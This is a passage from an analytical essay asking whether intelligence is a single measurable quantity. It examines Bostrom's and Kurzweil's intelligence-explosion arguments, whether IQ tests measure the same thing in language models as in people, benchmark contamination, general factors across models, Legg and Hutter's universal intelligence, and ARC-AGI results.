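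Neither the person nor Machine A dominates the other. If all four abilities count equally, the person averages slightly more, 62.5 to A's 61.25. If arithmetic counts double, A leads by 68 to 58. So ranking all three agents requires deciding how much each ability counts.

It is even harder to say how many times more intelligent B is than the person. B's score is 2.45 times the person's in arithmetic but 1.125 times in reading moods, and adding easy questions to either test would change the ratio for that test.

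Kelly's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his premise. Intelligence has four dimensions in this example, yet "Machine B is smarter than the person" has a clear meaning. He would be right that "Machine A is smarter than the person" has no meaning until someone chooses weights for the dimensions.

### What Bostrom wrote

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is close to dominance and includes no overall score.

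Being better than people in "virtually all" domains isn't quite dominance, because the phrase allows exceptions. The number of exceptions depends on how finely we divide the domains. "Better at virtually everything" also can't rank every group of agents, because four agents could form a circle in which each is better than the next at three abilities out of four, and the last is better than the first at three. This doesn't matter much if the only question is whether a particular machine has overtaken people.

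The word "greatly" requires some idea of distance within each domain. Chess has one, because a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. Many other domains have nothing comparable.

Other passages suggest that Bostrom didn't believe in a single scale. He points out that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar and that calculators are better at arithmetic. He also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, based on speed, many minds working together, and quality of thinking. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* notes that these forms differ in what they can do directly, and Bostrom allows that they may have no definite order.

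The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a reply to Davis titled *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply quotes an endnote in which Bostrom says that one could instead represent an agent's abilities as "a hypersurface in a multidimensional space".

Yet Bostrom also describes a machine reaching "approximate parity" with a human baseline, then matching the combined ability of all humanity, and finally going far beyond it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this passage as an example of the linear view. The objection does not undermine his starting point, that the best AI of the time was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric". If every reasonable set of weights gives that result, nobody has to choose one. But judging parity does require a choice, because a machine with uneven abilities could reach it years earlier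 under one set of weights than under another.

### IQ points for embryos and machines

Bostrom does use IQ as a quantity when he discusses choosing embryos for their genes. He and Carl Shulman had estimated the effects of such selection, as *SRG 4*, another guide to the book, mentions. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect choice would gain

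7.5 × 1.54 ≈ 11.5 points

and the best of a hundred would gain 18.8. Gains of this size mostly stay within the range where psychologists have tested many people. But the table in *Superintelligence* also allows for up to 130 points after ten generations of selection. An IQ of 230 is almost nine standard deviations above average, a level that fewer than one person in 10^17 would reach on a bell curve. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived. Such a score can't describe anyone's rank among people, so it has to be an extrapolation on a scale whose units nobody has tested.

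Bostrom rejected IQ as a measure of machine intelligence. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, "We would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." He thought we wouldn't even know whether it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult, because it might be a bundle of programs that solve test questions and do little else.

So Müller was wrong if he meant that Bostrom's whole case assumes a single scale, but he had a point about the lack of discussion. The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom switches between three meanings of "intelligence" in the book: the ability to do most of what people can do, a quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It also argues that no single meaning makes all his conclusions likely. The switch to a quantity matters most in his account of how quickly a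 machine could improve itself.

### The growth equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* increases as

dI/dt = O/R

where *O* is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Suppose *R* stays constant and the system does the work of improving itself, so that *O* = *cI* for some constant *c*. The solution is

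I(t) = I(0) × e^(ct/R)

which is exponential growth. Under other assumptions, one of Bostrom's curves reaches infinity after 18 months. He pointed out that physical limits would prevent this, and MIRI notes that he described the equations as "intended for illustration only".

But if intelligence only puts systems in order, the equation doesn't show how intelligence grows. Let *J* be the logarithm of *I*. *J* puts every system in the same order as *I*, but it grows at the constant rate *c*/*R*, so the explosion becomes a straight line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligent beings can be placed in a linear order. They could have made the stronger claim that a linear order isn't enough, since *I* and *J* give the same order and only *I* grows exponentially.

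But changing the scale doesn't change the date on which a machine passes any particular milestone. Bostrom sorts transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long they take. The summary in *Superintelligence 6* gives decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. If performance on stated tasks defines both ends of the transition, the claim that takeoff will be fast is about calendar time and needs no scale of intelligence. Davis is still right that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is weaker without the scale, because the equation gives no reason to expect days instead of decades unless somebody can measure its inputs.

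*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* turns this into a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there is no single variable to put into the equation. If it is a single quantity like IQ, a machine could have a lot of it and still be bad at building AI.

A commenter on the essay replied that a machine could improve several variables at once. The mathematics allows for this. Suppose a system has programming skill *x* and research judgement *y*, and each helps the other to grow:

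dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = ax

If both abilities start at the same level, they grow exponentially at the rate *a*. Van der Maas and colleagues' model of how children's abilities help one another works on the same principle. But growth can stall if one necessary ability doesn't improve with the others. For example, if the next improvement depends on a year-long experiment, better programming may not bring it any sooner. The equations for many abilities avoid a single quantity by assuming a separate quantity for each ability.

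### Chalmers's version

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers offered an argument for an intelligence explosion that doesn't mention intelligence. MIRI quotes it in its reply to Davis and finds it, if anything, more plausible than Bostrom's version. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can create systems that are better at programming than people are.
2. Those systems can create systems that are better still, and so on.
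3. Programming ability goes together with various specific reasoning abilities.

Therefore, unless something gets in the way, those reasoning abilities will explode.

This helps, because researchers can test programming ability directly, for instance by timing how long a system takes to complete a job. But a series of improvements isn't necessarily an explosion. If the first new system gains half a unit of ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, every system is better than the last but the total gain never exceeds one unit. Anyone making the argument still has to say how large each step is, though only for programming.

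The correlation claimed in Step 3 could hold for people but not for machines. MIRI's reply says there is no obvious reason to expect a number even as informative as *g* for artificial general intelligence, especially in its early stages. It instead proposes several questions, which can have answers even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. Will some ability, such as programming, make it easier to improve that same ability further? Will those improvements speed up or keep stalling? Will the other abilities people care about follow, or lag far behind? How long will all this take?

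MIRI also defends vague quantities with the example of a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. He can't measure that level, and historians would now divide it into many kinds of knowledge, but his prediction is better than believing that nothing will change. This is a fair defence of the general idea of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't help anyone predict when one will happen, since the merchant couldn't have said whether the rise would take a century or four thousand years.

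### A rough ranking, as with fitness

Physical fitness isn't a single quantity either. One athlete may be the better sprinter and another the better high jumper, but people who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so it makes sense to call someone fairly fit. Mental abilities are correlated too, so people can be roughly ranked by intelligence in the same way.

Correlations between abilities can make it much more likely that one person is better than another at all of them. Suppose four abilities follow bell curves and each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. If you pick two people at random, one will be better than the other at all four abilities 40 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if the abilities were unrelated. With ten abilities, the figures are 18 percent and 0.2 percent. So even with strong correlations, most pairs of people can't be ranked by dominance alone,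 but an average score will usually favour the person who is better at more of the abilities.

The writer Sarah Constantin used *g* to defend the idea of superhuman intelligence against the psychologist Steven Pinker. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts on his blog, she pointed out that Pinker accepts *g* as a valid statistical finding, and asked whether it was so unreasonable to think that *g* measures something that would still make sense if extended beyond people.

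The assumption that people and machines can be measured on a single scale of intelligence isn't unreasonable, but correlations among people don't establish it, just as ranking people by fitness doesn't show whether a motorcycle is fitter than a gymnast.

Comparisons between species show that a large difference in ability can be obvious without a scale. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, answers "No". It agrees with Davis that intelligence is complicated and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But it points out that people far outdo chimpanzees, and argues that machines could similarly outdo people.

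The comparison makes such a gap conceivable, but doesn't show that one is likely. Davis suggests that a supercomputer might instead be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no comparable gain in power.

### Kurzweil's billion

Kurzweil relies on a scale of intelligence more than Bostrom does. He wrote in 2005 that by the mid-2040s "the intelligence created per year" would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He got the billion by dividing the computing power of a year's new computers, 10^35 calculations per second, by that of all human brains, 10^26. He then replaced the word "computation" with "intelligence" without giving a rule for converting one into the other.

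In the same book, Kurzweil estimated that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state in ways that amount to about 10^42 calculations per second. By the arithmetic he used for computers, the rock would be 10^16 times as intelligent as humanity. He rejected that conclusion, writing that the rock does no useful work because its atoms are in effect arranged at random. But if organisation matters that much, the billionfold figure needs an estimate of how well organised the computers of the 2040s will be.

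Kurzweil also proposed an "equivalence principle" for judging how efficiently an object computes. A wasteful method gets credit only for the calculations that a simpler method would need to get the same result. By that principle, nobody can say how much useful computing a future machine will do without knowing the simplest way to do the same job.

The multiple also depends on which estimate of the brain's computation Kurzweil uses, although changing the estimate doesn't change what any person or machine can do. The multiple falls from a billion to a million if he uses his figure of 10^19 calculations per second for copying a particular person. It rises to a hundred billion if he uses the 10^14 he adopted in 2024.

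A more charitable reading is that Kurzweil was counting minds. If 10^16 calculations per second can run one human-level mind, then 10^35 can run 10^19 of them, or a billion for every one of ten billion people. This claim is clear and would be extraordinary if true. But a billion average chess players don't add up to one player who is a billion times as good, and the number of human-level minds likewise doesn't tell us how intelligent a single mind could be.

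Ratios of speed also have a clear meaning. Davis objected that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI replied that saving time is what worries Bostrom. A community of artificial scientists who thought a million times as fast as people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, though some experiments would still take as long as they do now. The objection to a single scale of intelligence therefore applies to "a billion times more intelligent" but not to "a million times faster".

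### Which claims need the scale

The two authors' claims require quite different amounts of measurement:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kurzweil) | A verdict from judges |
| Machines will greatly exceed people in virtually all domains (Bostrom) | A list of domains, and a way to compare performance in each |
| The change from human-level AI to superintelligence could take days (Bostrom) | A test for each stage, and a calendar |
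| A machine will reach parity with the human baseline (Bostrom) | Weights for the different abilities |
| Machine intelligence could grow exponentially (Bostrom) | Amounts of intelligence |
| The intelligence created in a year will be a billion times humanity's (Kurzweil) | Amounts of intelligence, with a true zero |

The last two claims fail if intelligence isn't a quantity. This is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than for Bostrom, because Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity depends on the billionfold increase. He could keep the date as a forecast about computing power, but he would need another reason to expect a transformation that year. His forecast for the Turing test doesn't depend on that increase. The claim about parity can still hold once somebody states the weights.

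Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, also argued that the difference between Einstein and a "village idiot" is tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse. He therefore expected machines to take much longer to get from mouse to person than from an average person to Einstein. Davis accepts that the first difference is tiny but denies that the conclusion follows, partly because scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share. Bostrom's comparison needs a scale that covers mice, people and machines if it is about amounts of intelligence. He could restate it as a prediction about how many years machines will take between specific achievements, but he would then need evidence about how hard each step is.

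Bostrom's central worry, a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, requires only something close to dominance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a different objection to it, which is that they expect AI to keep some weaknesses people don't have, because it works so differently from a brain. They think a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities is much more likely than superiority in virtually every domain. This is a prediction about what engineers will build, and people would have to test machines on many different abilities to find out whether it is right.

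## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in machines?

An obvious way to test machines on many abilities is to give them the tests psychologists already use on people. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Grok-4.20 and GPT 5.4 Pro had both scored 145 on a public puzzle test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society. Only about one person in 740 should score higher. But we can't interpret a machine's 145 as we would a person's unless the test has measurement invariance, meaning that a given score represents the same thing in both groups. Psychologists developed this idea to compare groups of people, and intelligence tests can lack it even then.

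### Grandfathers and grandsons

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, according to two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise was faster in some countries. Dutch men who took a puzzle test for the military draft in 1982 averaged 20 points more than those who took it in 1952. Scores have since fallen in several countries.

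Taken at face value, the Dutch figures mean that the average conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of 80 by 1982 standards, below about 91 percent of the younger men. Such a large difference in ability between the generations is hard to believe. Part of the rise may have come from something else, such as more schooling or practice with puzzles.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a standard model to explain what invariance requires. In its simplest form,

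score = a + b × ability + error

where *b* is the test's loading on the ability and *a* is the expected score of somebody whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. If a test is invariant, people of equal ability have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. So *a* and *b* must be the same in both groups.

Suppose a subtest has *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, and the average ability of the older generation is zero. If average ability rises by one unit, the average score rises from 10 to 12. But if schools start drilling pupils in that kind of question, *a* could rise from 10 to 12 with no change in ability. We can't distinguish these cases using the average on one subtest, but we can by comparing several subtests. A real rise in ability raises each score in proportion to the subtest's loading, *b*, so a subtest with *b* = 2 should gain twice as much as one with *b* = 1. If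 one subtest gains far more than its loading implies, something besides the common ability has changed.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, compared generations in five datasets, including Dutch scores on the Wechsler test for adults from 1967 to 1999. They concluded that the tests weren't invariant, because on some subtests people of equal ability could expect different scores depending on their generation.

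Ability may still have risen, and an IQ score can still rank people within one generation. But a grandson who scores 15 points higher than his grandfather did is not necessarily one standard deviation more able. The strength of the general factor can also change. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that Austrians' scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between their abilities weakened, possibly because people were becoming more specialised.

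### Applying the check to machines

Dutch conscripts tested thirty years apart had the same kind of brain and took the same kind of test. Machines differ from people far more than those conscripts differed from each other. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

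Their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who gives intelligence tests to machines, because publishers check their tests only on people. It doesn't prove that the tests fail in machines, but repeating the check there is awkward because it requires a sample of machines, and nobody has settled what the sample should represent. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few originals. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population, since different prompts can make it answer like different people.

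Researchers have checked this with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers didn't group into the five traits that psychologists find in people, yet they could still score well on a common measure of internal consistency. A habit of agreeing matters less on IQ tests, because their questions have right answers. But the study suggests that a test can give consistent results in machines without measuring what it measures in people.

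### Questions a model has seen

A person normally sees the questions in an IQ test for the first time, while a language model may have trained on them. The website TrackingAI therefore uses an offline test of its own alongside the public Mensa Norway test. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. On the usual scale, 136 is in the top 1 percent of people and 116 is in the top 14 percent. The gap could be due to leaked answers or to the offline test being harder.

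Leaks probably don't explain all the progress. Jaš (2025) analysed models' results on online and offline tests and found that recent models often scored in the top tenth of people, whereas earlier models had mostly scored near the average.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found that they could recall the items in four common psychological questionnaires, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Academic test questions also end up in training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and judged 13.8 percent of them contaminated, including two-thirds of the philosophy questions.

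Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat a leaked question as a failure of invariance, because it is easier for a model that has memorised it than for an equally able model that hasn't. They compared how 47 older public models did on original questions and on paraphrases. To check the method, they also looked at models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. One of these fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when the wording changed. But the public models ranked almost the same on both versions, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings, and none moved more than three places.

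Leaked test questions seem to raise most public models' scores by similar amounts, so the models can still be ranked against one another. That doesn't help when comparing models with people, who haven't memorised the questions. If leaks add five points to every model's score, the models stay in the same order, but some may pass the human average without having become any more able.

### Memory, speed and the form of the question

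Some subtests work in people because human minds have limits that machines lack. In the Wechsler digit tests, people have to hold strings of up to nine digits in memory. A language model has the digits in its prompt and can refer back to them, so the task is more like copying from a page. For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice versions with strings of up to 1,600 items, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly.

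Vocabulary tests have a similar problem. They can rank people because fewer people know rare words than common ones, but Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that models did about equally well on both. The team also left out subtests that require a pencil or coloured blocks, so it couldn't score processing speed. Such a score would be hard to interpret anyway, since a model answers faster on faster chips.

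People and machines can also lose marks on the same test for different reasons. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used a task in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens without searching the same box needlessly. Eleven people had trouble remembering the boxes, scoring 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The models always had the record but had trouble using the information in front of them. Several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what the picture already showed.

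Even the answer format can change which model looks better. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models and people the same kind of text-based pattern puzzle, with either eight answer options or a blank to fill in.

| | Eight options | Own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| People (nine for each format) | 43% | 44% |

Claude was slightly ahead of GPT-5 with answer options and far behind without them, while the format made almost no difference to people. Letting models use tools raises the same difficulty. If a model may run programs, the Wechsler Arithmetic subtest mostly measures whether it can turn a short question into a line of code. An examiner wouldn't let a person use a calculator, but an AI developer can reasonably argue that the calculator is part of the system.

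### Abilities that come apart

An overall IQ is informative about a person partly because human abilities tend to go together. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues adapted the fourth edition of the Wechsler test for six models, and trained clinical psychologists scored the answers. These are three of the results, on the scale where people average 100:

| | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
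|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Gemini's three scores average 112, which sounds like a fairly bright person. But Gemini was in the top 1 percent on two of the scales and the bottom 0.1 percent on the third. Suppose verbal and perceptual scores correlate at 0.6 in people. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

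15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 13.4 points

and Gemini's 91-point gap is almost seven standard deviations. On a bell curve we would expect a gap that large in fewer than one person in 100 billion.

These models date from 2024, and later ones are much less uneven. The same team wrote new questions and gave them to successive models. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 percent of algebra puzzles in words, but only 28 percent of the equivalent puzzles in pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 percent of both. Scores also rose from 36 to 80 percent for completing visual patterns, and from 55 to 80 percent for spotting what was missing from a picture.

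Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to organise what they see "remained largely stagnant", and suspect a fundamental limit in how engineers build the models. Their latest results support this poorly, because progress on spotting missing details was considerable, though slower than on algebra. The new questions also lack human norms, so nobody can tell from these figures whether 80 percent is above or below an average person's score.

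### IQ scores without an IQ test

Some published "IQs" for AI don't come from an intelligence test. The website described in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) converts models' scores on AI benchmarks to IQs using curves that its makers calibrated by hand. They sensibly set lower ceilings for benchmarks they consider easy or likely to have leaked. But a model's IQ then depends on where the makers drew the curves, not on comparison with a norming sample, as a person's does.

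The forum post *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* compares AI with human competitors instead. In July 2026 AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. About one American every two years does the same, out of some 4.1 million born each year. That is one in 8 million, which corresponds to a "Math IQ" of 177. The calculation is correct, but most of those 4.1 million people never trained for the contest. The number therefore depends on how many people take up competitive mathematics as well as on how hard the problems are, and it covers only mathematics.

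### A general factor in machines

Some evidence suggests that machines also have something like a general factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that language models' abilities were interrelated, and asked whether this indicated general intelligence or only achievement. Haznitrama and colleagues later analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, compared with 39 percent for mental tests in the Scottish sample. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so any two should correlate at about 0.58 or more.

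*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) places models on a single scale of capability. It underlies Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, the method that gives some human intelligence tests their equal steps. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test that uses language models rather than people as its reference point, compares its estimates of ability with that index. Scales like these are useful for following progress in AI, but it is less clear what they measure.

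Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may correlate simply because larger models with more training data do better at everything. Suppose that within each generation of models, skill at law is unrelated to skill at programming, but each new generation is better at both. If differences between generations account for 75 percent of the variation in each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.75 across all models. A psychologist who tested children aged four to eighteen without adjusting for age would also find a very strong general factor, because older children do better on nearly every test. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age.

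Model size and the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation, because later training put OpenAI's o1 well above GPT-4o on Kaplan's scale, although the two were equally good at predicting text. Developers also share training methods and data sources, and they try to improve on many of the same benchmarks. Some of the general factor may therefore reflect what the industry has chosen to work on. A system from a developer with other priorities might not fit the pattern.

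Even if the factor reflects ability, it may not be the same ability as *g* in people. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on picture puzzles like Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists treat as a standard measure of fluid reasoning. The models' puzzle scores correlated only 0.09 with their average scores on general benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but the result does not support using a matrix test as a measure of general ability in machines.

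Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether models and people found the same versions of the tasks difficult. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the correlations with people were 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as those between one person and another. For the other eight models, they were near zero or negative. The comparison used only eleven people, but it suggests that a human test could work in some models but not in others.

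### Jagged profiles

Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Hendrycks and colleagues got a "jagged" result in 2025 when they applied their definition of AGI, which uses human test batteries, to AI models. In a jagged profile, abilities are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others.

By late 2026 AI's best results had become extraordinary. In November OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem about paths between the corners of many-dimensional shapes, as Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). That month OpenAI also reported, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), that the agents helping its researchers had completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.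 The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The results show that a task's difficulty for people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. AI was able to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while agents usually failed at programming jobs that OpenAI's engineers do as part of their work. The comparison isn't exact, because a published proof is a success that somebody chose to announce, while the agents' success rates include failures. Human specialists' abilities are uneven too, and few mathematicians could write OpenAI's serving code without training.

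### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine's silly mistakes, which critics often cite, no more prove that it isn't really intelligent than a high IQ score proves that it is. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence" because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we aren't used to.

Researchers can make an image-recognition program label a picture as something completely different by changing it in ways people can't see. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, which counts against some critics' conclusion that such programs had never learned the concepts at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everybody without leading us to conclude that people lack general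 intelligence.

By their argument, a foolish mistake can be strong evidence about a person's ability but weak evidence about a machine's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of very able people would make a certain mistake, compared with 30 percent of less able people. Seeing a person make it multiplies the odds that the person is less able by 30. If the figures for machines are 20 percent and 30 percent, because even the best machines have odd gaps in their abilities, the same mistake multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

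A high score can likewise be less informative about a machine than about a person, because abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

The argument applies only to conclusions drawn from a few mistakes. A system that fails at many kinds of task across many settings lacks breadth, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition of general intelligence implies. An isolated weakness can also matter greatly in practice. If a machine can do every part of a surgeon's job except tell left from right, hospitals can't use it as a surgeon, however intelligent it is in other ways.

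*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "ascription fallacy" to infer that a machine thinks as people do because it matches them closely. A defender of human tests might rely on this inference to argue that the machine should also share people's other abilities. The paper's main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but Da Pelo and colleagues found that on one standard experiment, language models without that training could do about as well if they had a description of the task. Success at predicting human choices is therefore weak evidence that a model works as a human mind does.

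Measurement invariance matters less when a test samples the job itself. If a machine accurately translates contracts it hasn't seen before, under conditions like those of the job, then it can translate contracts, whatever happens inside it. Invariance becomes essential when somebody uses a score as evidence of abilities the test didn't include. IQ tests depend on that inference, because very few people are interested in matrix puzzles themselves.

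## Are there better measures of human-level ability?

Besides tests made for people, researchers have proposed measures for machines, or for both people and machines. The last premise of the sceptical argument is that none of these measures is good enough to tell when machines match human general intelligence. To judge that premise, we need to know what each measure counts, which people it uses for comparison, who chose the weights, and how today's systems score.

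### A formula for intelligence

The most ambitious proposal covers every possible agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it has observed.
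- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
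- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count most.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to rewards does better, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. A program that also plans one step ahead does better still, because it can give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

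Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They note that IQ tests rely on it too. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Even someone who accepts Occam's razor as a guide to prediction can doubt that success in a simple environment should count for more. Suppose the shortest program that simulates running a business is only 1,000 bits long, though it would surely be far longer. Running the business perfectly would then add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score.

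Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some programs run forever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness, which nobody can fully check either. A practical test could use a sample of environments, but Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score, so we can't say what score would count as human level. They suggest that the human brain may be too specialised to do much better than some learning algorithms.

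The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs, because the machine determines the programming language and therefore the length of each program. Switching to another machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expected that number to be small for any reasonable machine, but even a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 1,024.

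Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much this matters. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it no reward ever again once it does anything else.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, and every other program is about ten bits longer than before.

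The trap now has about 99.9 percent of the weight, and an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. A similar trick gives a near-zero score to AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine.

Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but there is no accepted test for which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate one another, but the method turned out to have no solution. Universal intelligence is a useful way to think about generality, but a forecaster can't use it to compare machines with people.

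### How fast a system learns

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how skilled it already is. He argued that developers can give a program almost any amount of skill at one task by training it on enough examples. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

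The first two versions of the test use puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24 percent of the private puzzles in the second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in December 2026.

Some of the progress may come from familiarity with the test. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt gave it only numbers, and concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

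The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few possible actions, but no instructions, and has to find out what the goal is. The designers kept out language and cultural symbols, so the games require only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. The score for completing a level is

(actions a person needed / actions the machine needed)²

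with a cap slightly above 100 percent. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and every game counts equally.

Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in nine months:

| 2026 | Model | Score | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
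| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| Soon after | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | OpenAI's |

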